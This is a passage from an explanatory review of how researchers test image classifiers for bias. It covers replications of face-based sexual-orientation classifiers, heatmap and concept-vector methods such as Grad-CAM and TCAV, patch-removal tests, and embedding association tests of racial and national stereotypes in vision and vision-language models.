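*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated the experiment on 20,910 dating photographs from many countries and added a blurring test. With one photograph per person, the VGG-Face model reached an AUC of 68% for men and 77% for women, and the landmark model reached 62% and 72%. Leuner then shrank each face to a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, which leaves 25 patches of colour and no recognisable feature. A model trained on these grids scored 63% for men and 72% for women, no worse than the landmark model, while a model trained on faces reduced to a single pixel did barely better than chance.

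Colour and lighting therefore appear to be enough to explain much of the result, but a flaw in Leuner's photographs makes the blurring result hard to interpret. About nine in ten of the pictures of gay people he downloaded came from sites exclusively for gay men or gay women, whereas all the pictures of straight people came from a general dating site. Leuner notes that sites may compress pictures differently. The sites may also have attracted users from different countries, and since he did not restrict the sample by race, a classifier could then use 25 patches of colour to separate the groups by skin tone.

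The outline of the face was Wang and Kosinski's strongest landmark cue, but in Leuner's thesis it was among the weakest, and the eyes were the best. Leuner also found little support for the camera-angle theory. The correlation between orientation and the upward or downward tilt of the head was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men, although Leuner had already discarded photographs with a tilt of more than 10 degrees. Balancing the men so that half of each group had facial hair lowered the AUC by only about one point, and balancing for glasses had a similar effect.

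Leuner also ran the models on six self-portraits by the critics, two per person, which differed in glasses, beard or make-up, and camera angle. All three models gave both portraits of each person the same label. Six pictures are too few to settle much, but the result is some evidence against the view that only these few changes matter.

A larger study, Dawei Wang's *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), avoided mixing sites by collecting photographs of 5,124 men and 10,340 women from one American dating site. Wang (not the Wang of the 2018 study) matched gay and straight people by age and number of photographs, used VGG-Face in the same way, and retrained the final step after every alteration. The table gives the AUC after averaging each person's photographs.

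| What the model received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cropped face | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| The crop with its central half covered | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Only the outermost 3.3% of the crop | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| The crop at 16 by 16 pixels | 59.4% | 62.3% |
| The crop as a single pixel | 56.3% | 52.9% |
| Twelve named attributes | 55.1% | 60.9% |

The twelve attributes came from commercial face analysis software and covered glasses, smiling, open eyes, six facial expressions and three head angles. For women, they recover about half of the full model's advantage over chance, and for men about a third. The rest could come from face shape, but it could equally come from make-up, beards, hair or lighting, which were not among the attributes.

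For men, shrinking the picture from 16 by 16 to 6 by 6 pixels barely lowered the score (from 59.4% to 59.3%), even though a nose is hardly visible in 36 pixels. These effects are real but modest. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 62% puts the group averages only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Psychologists usually call a difference of that size small to medium, although Wang describes the scores with half the picture covered as huge effects.

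Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might explain the darker skin in their composite of straight men. Dawei Wang tested this by measuring the brightness of the face and the background separately. Gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's in both, by almost the same amount, and lesbians' pictures were darker than straight women's in both. Hormones might lighten a man's face but not the background, so the simpler explanation is that the groups chose differently lit photographs.

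An anonymous reanalysis, which Gelman reported in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, also raises doubts about the original figures. It used the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared, and every AUC was below 57%. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis, and the shared data contained noise added to protect the participants, but he thought the gap was too large to dismiss as minor. The two replications make it unlikely that the whole effect is an error, but neither came close to 81% for men from a single photograph.

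Wang and Kosinski were right that the photographs people choose for a dating site carry information about their sexual orientation, but they did not show that this information comes from facial bone structure. Their critics showed that gay and straight people present themselves differently, and that these differences can predict orientation about as well as the classifier did, at least for women. They did not show that face shape contributes nothing.

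### Photographs that people did not choose

Standardised photographs would separate the two explanations better. Dawei Wang recommends taking pictures in a laboratory with everything outside the face, including the hair, covered, so that people cannot choose how they present themselves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which human judges did no better than chance on photographs with controlled pose, lighting and make-up. Even partial control reduced accuracy in an early study they describe. Participants identified gay men with about 58% accuracy at first, but with only 52% when the researchers used Facebook pictures posted by the men's friends.

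That evidence concerns human judges, and a network might pick up cues they miss. All the classifiers of sexual orientation above learned from photographs that people had chosen for themselves. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) studied political orientation using pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and dating sites. The algorithm picked the conservative out of a pair 72% of the time, and 69% of the time when both people had the same age, gender and ethnicity.

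A later study by Kosinski and colleagues (2024) used controlled photographs. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, predicted and actual political orientation still correlated at 0.22, so the predictions explained about 5% of the variation between people. The article objects that people may have tilted their heads differently even under these conditions. This result shows that some signal can survive when clothes and backgrounds are removed, but it can't be applied to sexual orientation, where the habits and possible causes are different.

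### Enough to predict the label, but perhaps unused

All these experiments show that a cue is enough for some level of accuracy, but they do not show whether a model relies on that cue when given the full image.

Suppose every basketball picture in a training set shows an orange ball on a wooden floor, and no other picture shows either. A model trained on crops of the ball will be right every time, and so will a model trained on crops of the floor. Now let a third model receive the whole picture and compute

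score = a · ball + b · floor,

where "ball" and "floor" are 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is not. Any two weights that add up to 1 give every basketball picture a score of 1 and every other picture a score of 0. The model could rely on the ball alone (a = 1, b = 0), on the floor alone (a = 0, b = 1), or on both equally. Accuracy is perfect in each case, and the two cropping experiments come out the same.

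Real pictures contain this kind of redundancy too. In the COCO experiment, the background with the person covered gave an AUC of 70.8%, yet removing the background from the full picture lowered the AUC by only 0.7 points. These figures don't establish whether the original network judged gender largely by the background or ignored it, since the person's appearance could make up for a missing background either way. Similarly, balancing Leuner's data for beards changed little, perhaps because other cues filled the gap.

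In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang retrained the last step for every degree of blurring and masking, so a model that scores above chance on the border of a picture shows only that the border is informative. The model for whole faces may have had quite different weights. The article's summary therefore goes too far when it presents the results as showing how the algorithm used differences in presentation.

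A tester could paint out the players in ImageNet's basketball pictures and train a new network on the edited images. If it still recognised basketball almost perfectly, the players' skin colour would not be needed to recognise basketball, but the original network might still depend on it. To find out, the tester would have to run the original network on counterfactual pairs, such as the same game with players of a different skin colour.

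## Where a classifier looks and which concepts move its answer

A tester can examine a model through its gradients, without retraining it on altered pictures. A gradient measures how fast a label's score would rise if each number inside the model rose slightly. Testers use gradients to make heatmaps of the parts of a picture that support a label, and combine them with concept activation vectors to test whether more of a concept would raise the label's score.

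### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a widely used heatmap method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks. These networks slide small pattern detectors called filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet network that the *Grad-CAM* paper often uses, each grid has 14 by 14 cells.

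The calculation starts from the score y of one label. For each feature map Aₖ, it averages the gradient over all Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j).

This weight is positive if the filter's pattern supports the label and negative if it counts against it. The heat at each cell is the weighted sum of all the feature maps there, with negative totals set to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

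The program then stretches the grid to the size of the picture and lays it on top.

In an invented example, a network scores a photograph of a woman for the label "nurse". One feature map responds to long hair and another to white coats. The hair map has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 2 at her head, so that cell gets a heat of 1. The coat map has a weight of −0.2 and a value of 3 at her chest, which gives −0.6, and negative values are set to 0. The heatmap highlights her head but doesn't show that her coat counted against "nurse". To see that, the tester has to reverse the sign of the gradient, a variant the paper also describes.

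The score can be for any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption or an answer to a question. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part and the heatmap for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

A tester can draw a heatmap for a label that the model gives almost no probability. In one experiment, tiny changes to a picture of a cat and a dog made VGG-16 assign a probability above 99.99% to "airliner" and almost none to either animal. The heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mislead someone testing for stereotypes, because a heatmap for "criminal" could highlight a face even if the model gave that label almost no probability.

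### Doctors and nurses

The same paper used heatmaps to look for bias in a classifier. The researchers took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but classified only 82% of a test set correctly. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

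The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, the new heatmaps highlighted a nurse's short sleeves and a doctor's white coat and stethoscope. The original network had also labelled that nurse correctly, but its heatmap highlighted the face.

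A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 85.5% of the original training pictures, the average of 78% for doctors and 93% for nurses. With equal numbers of men and women in each job, the same rule would be right half the time. If the test set was roughly balanced, a network that scored 82% must have used cues besides gender.

The improvement is also uncertain because the paper doesn't report the size of the test set. If it had 100 pictures, a rise of eight points would occur by chance about one time in ten. The added photographs changed the gender balance, but they may also have introduced new uniforms and backgrounds, which could have contributed to the improvement.

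### Why a highlighted face is ambiguous

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the first network had learned a gender stereotype. The errors and the skewed training pictures support that conclusion better than the heatmaps do. Each cell of a heatmap is a sum over all the feature maps, so it doesn't show which maps contributed. In the invented example, the heat of 1 at the woman's head came from long hair. The heat there would be the same if the network ignored hair and responded to skin tone, with a weight of 0.25 and a value of 4, or if it combined eyebrows, make-up and jawline into a representation of gender.

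A much sharper heatmap would have the same problem, because skin tone, age and gender are all visible in the same part of the picture. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Explainability* that even a faithful map shows only where a model focused, not what it focused on. In the heatmaps of Indian grooms, for example, a highlighted face could mean that the network responded to skin tone, a beard or jewellery.

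Some cues, such as lighting and image quality, have no particular place in the picture. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) points out that people will miss a bias that comes from these cues because they expect to find an object in a heatmap. The average colour of a COCO picture is another such cue, and it was enough to predict gender better than chance.

A highlighted region may also matter less than its brightness suggests. To check this, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 pictures and measured how the classifier's score changed. The brightness of a patch and the change in score had a rank correlation of only 0.25. Three earlier methods did slightly worse, at 0.17 to 0.22.

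### How TCAV tests a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that starts from a concept instead of a place in the image. The tester chooses a concept (such as "striped"), a label (such as "zebra") and one layer of the model.

The first step is to collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures for comparison. Thirty pictures per concept were enough for one of the paper's tests. The concept doesn't have to be one of the model's labels, and the pictures can come from outside its training data.

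The tester then runs both sets through the model and records the chosen layer's numbers for each picture. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of numbers. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept pictures.

Next comes the directional derivative, which measures how the label's score responds to a tiny step in that direction. Let f(x) be the layer's numbers for a picture x, and let h be the rest of the model, which turns those numbers into the label's score. Then

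S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

In a layer with only two numbers, suppose the gradient ∇h is (0.4, −0.1) and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then

S(x) = 0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.1) × 0.8 = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16.

The result is positive, so moving this picture's representation slightly towards "striped" would raise its score for "zebra".

The tester repeats this calculation for every picture of the class and counts the positive results:

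TCAV score = (number of class pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class pictures).

If 70 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive derivative, the score is 0.70. A score near 1 means the concept raises the label's score for almost every picture in the class, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.16.

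Any set of pictures yields a direction, even a meaningless set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", and this test rejected it. But with so many runs, even a negligible effect can pass. If the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic would be

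(0.52 − 0.50) ÷ (0.1 ÷ √500) ≈ 4.5,

far above the usual threshold of about 2.

The paper offers a relative version for concepts that resemble each other. To test for stripes, for example, the tester replaces the random pictures with pictures of dotted and meshed textures. The direction then measures how striped something is compared with those textures.

### Ping-pong balls and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were unsurprising, such as the importance of "red" for "fire engine". But the networks were also sensitive to gender and race, although neither is among their labels. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". The researchers also tested concepts for East Asian, Latino, African and Caucasian people on "ping-pong ball". The TCAV scores supported the link between ping-pong balls and East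 Asian people that Stock and Cisse had first reported from individual errors.

The signal for race grew stronger towards the output layer, while stripes already affected "zebra" in earlier layers. This is some evidence that the network responded to more than a patch of red, since a response to red alone should have appeared in the early layers, which mostly represent edges, colours and textures. Later layers combine these into objects and people, but the objects include shirts, tables and sports halls, so the pattern doesn't show whether the network responded to the players or to what usually surrounds them.

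The published results for "ping-pong ball" also lack a control for red clothing. The errors Stock and Cisse found involved Asian people dressed in red, but Kim and colleagues show results only for the four groups of people. A direction for red clothing might have scored just as high.

### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV identifies the right cue by training networks whose cues they could check. They wrote a word at the bottom of each picture in a collection of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, the word always matched the picture. In three others, they replaced some or all of the words with random ones. They trained one network on each set, then tested all four on pictures without captions. A network must have relied on the object if it stayed accurate, and on the caption if it did much worse.

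TCAV closely matched these results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the picture's importance and its TCAV score both rose as the captions became less reliable.

The researchers then showed 50 people recruited online heatmaps from two of the networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random ones. In each of six tasks, participants saw four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in roughly the same share of wrong answers as right ones. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods tested led people to the correct cue, the other did not.

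Neither method was Grad-CAM, whose coarser maps might have been easier to read. Even so, the task should have suited heatmaps, because the caption and the object were much farther apart than hair and skin tone are.

The experiment also suited TCAV because the caption was easy to isolate. The researchers made concept pictures for it by keeping the word and scrambling all the other pixels, which no tester can do with a person's race.

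### What a concept direction contains

A concept activation vector captures whatever separates the concept pictures from the comparison pictures. If the photographs of East Asian people show more indoor lighting, dark hair or sportswear than the comparison pictures, the "East Asian" direction will include those differences. It could then raise the score for "ping-pong ball" because of surface features such as lighting or sportswear rather than race.

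Kim and colleagues made a "CEO" direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because of the suits CEOs wear, which suggests that the direction partly represented clothing. The researchers treat such sorting as a way to confirm that a direction has the intended meaning and to discover biases in the concept pictures.

The 500 repetitions don't protect against this, because they change the random pictures but keep the same concept pictures. Anything the concept pictures share, such as lighting, is present in every run, so a direction that captures lighting instead of the intended concept can easily pass the significance test.

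*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) makes the same objection in general terms. Concepts such as cars and roads often appear together, so TCAV can attribute the effect of one to the other. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. Both networks had to detect striped triangles, whatever their colour. Only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers of the first network, but "red" did too in the second.

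The high score for "red" could mean that the network relied on red, or only that its "red" direction overlapped with its "triangle" direction. TCAV can't distinguish between these. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading and think the network is unlikely to have used colour, because it missed none of the striped triangles, which appeared in 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures. But in the second set of pictures, red always meant a triangle was present, so the network could have used it as additional evidence without making any mistakes. The same uncertainty applies to race and anything that accompanies it in the concept pictures.

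They also found that directions for mutually exclusive colours tended to point away from each other, so the "red" direction partly meant "not blue" and "not green". Similarly, a relative direction for East Asian people partly means "not white" or "not Black". A high score for that direction could therefore arise because white or Black players lower the classifier's score for "ping-pong ball", even if East Asian players don't affect it.

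A concept's effect can include changes in the features that accompany it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) examines a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. Make-up also changes how arched the eyebrows and how pointed the nose appear. The estimated effect of make-up was larger when the calculation included these changes than when it treated each concept as independent. A tester who studies race must similarly decide whether hairstyle counts as part of the concept or as a separate cue. The tester can't get the answer from the data, and the score may depend on it.

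The choice of comparison pictures also affects accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and looked for directions that matched the features doctors check for. Linear classifiers separated pictures with these features from random comparison pictures with 50% to 65% accuracy. When experts had marked the comparison pictures as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. For dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the photograph, it was 80% to 90%. These surface features were easier to capture than subtle medical ones, so a direction that separates its pictures well may not be the one the tester wanted.

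### Why scores change between runs and layers

Repeating a TCAV test with different random pictures can change the conclusion. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a tester could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of the direction shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many reduces it to about a tenth. Their experiments confirm this for several image classifiers and for vision-language models, including CLIP.

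The TCAV score, however, often stopped becoming more stable as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to pictures whose derivative is close to zero. For example, a picture with the gradient (0.4, −0.3) has a derivative of exactly 0 along the concept direction (0.6, 0.8). A new set of random pictures can turn that direction slightly. At about (0.61, 0.79), the derivative is 0.007 and the picture counts as a full "yes", while at about (0.59, 0.81) it is −0.007 and the picture counts as a "no". All pictures in a class share the same direction, so many borderline pictures can switch together.

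Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the available random pictures among many runs and averaging the results to get a stable score. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. In their recommended version, each picture contributes

Φ(S(x) / τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of that picture's derivative across repeated estimates of the direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.07 (an invented figure), a derivative of 0.16 contributes 0.99, and derivatives of 0.007 and −0.007 contribute 0.54 and 0.46. Under the paper's assumptions, the contribution is the probability that the true derivative is positive. A tester can also make the transition between 0 and 1 steeper, and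 in the limit this gives the original count again.

The researchers tested this on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 new estimates of the direction for each setting. The original count varied most between estimates, and a flatter version of the new score, tuned to match the average of several runs, varied least. They therefore recommend using all the pictures to estimate one direction rather than dividing them among several runs. The new scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the old ones.

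Schnoor and colleagues' correction makes the score steadier, but it cannot fix a direction that is itself wrong. Some attributes are more common in some bird species than in others, so a direction for an attribute can partly reflect the species. To reduce this, the researchers compared pictures with and without the attribute within each species and then averaged the differences. The results sometimes differed considerably from those of the ordinary direction.

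The same approach could improve the ping-pong test. A tester could compare images of East Asian people with images of other people in the same setting, such as a sports hall, office or street, and average the differences across settings into one direction. Lighting and backgrounds would then contribute much less to that direction. The tester would still have to match clothing within each setting.

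The result can also depend on which layer is tested. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" raised the scores of "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones. They then tested 16 concepts on six classes. For 14% of the concept-class pairs, at most three-quarters of the layers agreed on whether the concept raised or lowered the score. They suggest that different layers represent different parts of a concept, and recommend testing several layers. The growing signal for "ping-pong ball" may therefore not measure the same thing in every layer.

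According to *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Grad-CAM and TCAV could reveal only very strong biases, and both gave poor estimates of how much the bias harmed accuracy. Their explanations also sometimes suggested a bias in models that didn't have it.

### Removing one patch at a time

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process each one as a separate unit, called a token. A transformer can work with some of its tokens missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to replace gradient heatmaps with a direct test. Their models divide a picture into 196 patches. They remove one patch at a time and record how far the probability of the correct label falls:

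influence of patch k = (probability with all patches) − (probability without patch k).

Covering part of a picture with a black or grey square can itself cause errors, while removing a token leaves nothing in its place. In one of the paper's examples, a convolutional network labelled a partly covered panda "soccer ball".

The researchers look for possible shortcuts using the boxes that annotators drew around the labelled object in ImageNet pictures. They compute an index by dividing the influence of the most influential patch outside the box by that of the most influential patch inside it. If removing the first patch lowers the probability by 10 points and removing the second lowers it by 5, the index is 2. An index above 1 means the most influential patch in the picture lies outside the box.

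Kang and colleagues compared three models with the same design but different training methods. On pictures that all three labelled correctly, the average index was between 0.35 and 0.68. For "ping-pong ball" it was between 3.18 and 4.83, among the three highest of all classes in every model. For "basketball" it was 1.76 and 1.68 in two models and not among the ten highest in the third. In sports pictures with people, they found that the models tended to focus on the person instead of the labelled object.

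The index for ping-pong balls is high partly because of how it is calculated. The ball often fills a single patch, so the index compares the strongest of almost 200 patches outside the box with the only patch inside it. Even if influence were spread at random, the strongest patch would usually be outside the box. The researchers list very small objects as one reason for high values, along with boxes that miss part of the object. They have not checked the index against known shortcuts.

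They also compared their method with Grad-CAM by hiding the patches that each rated most important. In the model trained on labels, hiding 20 patches lowered the probability of the correct label by 20 percentage points with the new method and by 11 with Grad-CAM. This test is biased towards the new method, which selects patches by how much their removal lowers that same probability. A second check measured the effect of adding noise to the object or to its surroundings. It agreed with the new method on whether a picture's index was above 1 in about 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the index.

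Removing one patch at a time can also miss redundant cues, such as a player's face and jersey, because the classifier can still rely on one when the other is removed. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such interactions between patches.

Like a heatmap, a patch's influence shows where a cue is but not what it is. In a table tennis picture, a patch on the player could be influential because of the face, the red shirt or the raised arm. The high index for "ping-pong ball" suggests that these models recognise the class largely by what surrounds the ball, including the players. The index doesn't show whether an East Asian player would raise the score more than a white player in the same shirt and pose.

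## Group and country associations stored inside the model

Heatmaps and concept activation vectors explain one label at a time. An embedding association test sets the labels aside and compares the representations themselves.

### From reaction times to distances

The test comes from psychology. In 1998 Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant words. Another round swaps these pairings. Most people are faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly a person associates flowers with pleasantness.

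In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues adapted the test to computer models of language by replacing speed with the distance between word representations. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) extended it to pictures.

The tester chooses two target sets, X and Y, and two attribute sets, A and B. X could be sombreros, Y cowboy hats, A street scenes from Mexico and B street scenes from the United States. For each target picture w, the tester computes

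s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B,

where cos is the cosine similarity between two representations. A positive s means that the hat lies closer to the Mexican scenes. The effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose three sombreros have s values of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, and three cowboy hats have 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01 (invented figures). The averages are 0.06 and 0.02, and the standard deviation of all six values is 0.032, so

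d = (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ 0.032 ≈ 1.3.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With sets of equal size, this version of d cannot exceed 2, because moving the sets apart also increases the standard deviation.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce such a difference. There are 20 ways to divide six hats into two sets of three. Two of them, including the real one, give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. Even if every sombrero had scored higher than every cowboy hat, p could not have fallen below 1/20, so tests with few pictures can easily miss a real association.

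The score is also relative, so it could be high because cowboy hats lie close to the American scenes, even if sombreros lie no closer to the Mexican scenes than to the American ones. Steed and Caliskan point out that the score describes the chosen pictures, and applies to the wider concept only if those pictures represent it well.

### Models trained without labels

Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel of a small picture, and SimCLRv2 learned to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture.

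They repeated 15 tests from research on people. In eight, at least one model showed a significant association in the expected direction. Across both models, 13 of the 30 results were significant at the lenient 10% level, where chance alone would produce about three. The table shows some of the effect sizes, and an asterisk marks results that were not significant.

| Association tested | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
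|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant pictures, insects with unpleasant ones | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Light skin with pleasant pictures, dark skin with unpleasant ones | 1.26 | −0.19* |
| European Americans with America, Asian Americans with foreign places | 0.25* | 0.47* |

The last test is the closest to a national stereotype, but it had only six pictures in each set, and small sets can give misleading results. With six pictures of each group, iGPT placed Black people somewhat closer than white people to pleasant pictures (−0.62, not significant). With 40 different pictures of each group, it placed white people much closer (1.16).

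To check for false alarms, Steed and Caliskan randomly divided the pictures from the flower test 1,000 times. About 10% of the tests on these random splits were significant at the 10% level and about 1% at the 1% level, as expected by chance. But the sets in a real test are not random and can differ in lighting, colour or framing as well as in subject. Steed and Caliskan tried to limit this by using several pictures per concept and plain backgrounds, but the people and objects themselves could still differ, including in brightness.

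### The same associations in untrained networks

*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) ran 39 association tests on networks that shared one design, ResNet-50. Eleven were trained on ImageNet without labels and one with labels. For comparison, the study included untrained networks with random weights, which could not have learned any stereotype. These still showed 13 "biases", including a link between Black people and weapons.

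The likely cause is that the pictures themselves are similar. Imagine a model that represents each picture by only two numbers, its shares of light and dark pixels. A portrait of a light-skinned person might be (0.7, 0.3), one of a dark-skinned person (0.4, 0.6), a bright rainbow (0.8, 0.2) and a dim morgue (0.3, 0.7). Then

s(light-skinned person) = 0.987 − 0.724 = 0.263,

s(dark-skinned person) = 0.740 − 0.983 = −0.243.

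On the test, this model would appear to associate light skin with pleasantness, although it only counts light and dark pixels. A network with random weights also preserves differences in brightness, so it tends to place bright pictures close together.

Sirotkin and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the pixels of the target pictures, such as those of weapons and tools. Shuffling destroys every shape but keeps the pixel values. Eleven of the 13 associations remained. One of them, a difference in pleasantness between pictures of Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump, became more significant. The researchers also note that the pleasant pictures in these tests were brighter than the unpleasant ones.

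The permutation test cannot detect this problem because it shows only that two sets of pictures differ by more than chance, and the difference may have been there before training. A tester therefore needs to run the same pictures through several untrained copies of the network and count an association as learned only if it is clearly stronger after training. Shuffling pixels is a weaker control, since the link between men and careers vanished after shuffling even though it appeared in the untrained networks. That link presumably came from simple patterns or layout rather than overall brightness.

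The link between flowers and pleasantness holds up when trained networks are compared with untrained ones. Its effect size was −0.54 in the final layer of the untrained networks and about 1.7 or more in several trained ones. The link between Black people and weapons fails the same test, because it was strong in most layers of the untrained networks. It was absent from their final layer, but none of the twelve trained networks clearly showed it in that layer either. Steed and Caliskan found the link in two other models, but those models also need to be compared with untrained networks before the results can count as evidence of a stereotype.

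The training task made a difference overall. In the final layer, the contrastive networks, which learn to represent altered copies of a picture similarly, showed 8 to 12 associations significant at the 1% level. A network trained to detect how far a picture was rotated showed none. The networks shared the same design, training pictures and test pictures, so the test pictures alone cannot explain the difference.

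*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that models trained on the same data can show opposite biases, and that a model's training method, design and size all matter. This complicates the view that a model simply absorbs whatever occurs together in its training data. Among CLIP models, by contrast, Ghate and colleagues found that the training dataset mattered far more than the design. Captions may explain the difference, since they link specific words to each picture, while more depends on the training method when a model learns from pictures alone.

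### Who counts as American

Association tests can also compare pictures with words if the model represents both in the same space. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used this method to test models for a stereotype that psychologists had already measured in people. In 2005, Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji found that Americans paired American symbols more easily with white faces than with Asian ones.

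The pictures came from the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 portraits that Birhane and colleagues later used to test for "criminal" labels. The portraits show Asian, Black, Latina/o and white volunteers, all recruited in the United States. Everyone wears an identical grey T-shirt and faces the camera against a white background, and each face fills the same area.

Wolfe and Caliskan tested three vision-language models. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. SLIP was trained on 15 million, with additional training on different crops of the same picture. BLIP was trained on 129 million and can also write captions and answer questions.

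One test compared the portraits with two sets of eight words, one including "we" and "our" and the other "they" and "others". Other tests used a sentence, such as "a photo of someone who is patriotic" or "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America". In the table, a positive effect size means white people's portraits lie closer to the "we" words or to the sentence. An asterisk marks results that were not significant.

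| Test | White people compared with | CLIP | BLIP | SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" rather than "they" | Asian people | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| | Black people | −0.01* | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| | Latina/o people | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.49 |
| Patriotic | Asian people | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| | Black people | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.23 |
| | Latina/o people | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.15* |
| Immigrant | Asian people | −1.19 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
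| | Black people | −0.22 | −1.50 | 0.12* |
| | Latina/o people | −1.41 | −1.38 | −1.71 |

An effect size of 0.46 is modest. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random white person's portrait is closer to "we" than a random Asian person's about 63% of the time. The immigrant sentence has a larger effect size, 1.19, and under the same assumption the Asian person's portrait is closer to it about 80% of the time. Part of that association reflects the population, since Asian and Latina/o people in the United States are more often immigrants than white people are, but it can't show whether the person in a given portrait is an immigrant.

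A fourth test used a sentence about someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally. CLIP and BLIP placed it further from images of white people than from images of any other group, with an effect size of −3.10 for white compared with Black people in BLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan divide by the spread within the groups, so their values can exceed 2. In SLIP, the association with Asian and Black people was reversed. Wolfe and Caliskan point out that people also rate white Americans as less egalitarian. But the word "races" in the sentence may also have affected the result, because captions may use it more often when the people in a picture are not white.

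Wolfe and Caliskan then put a direct question to BLIP: "Is this person an American?"

| Group | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| White | 96.7% |
| Black | 68.5% |
| Latina/o | 61.1% |
| Asian | 2.8% |

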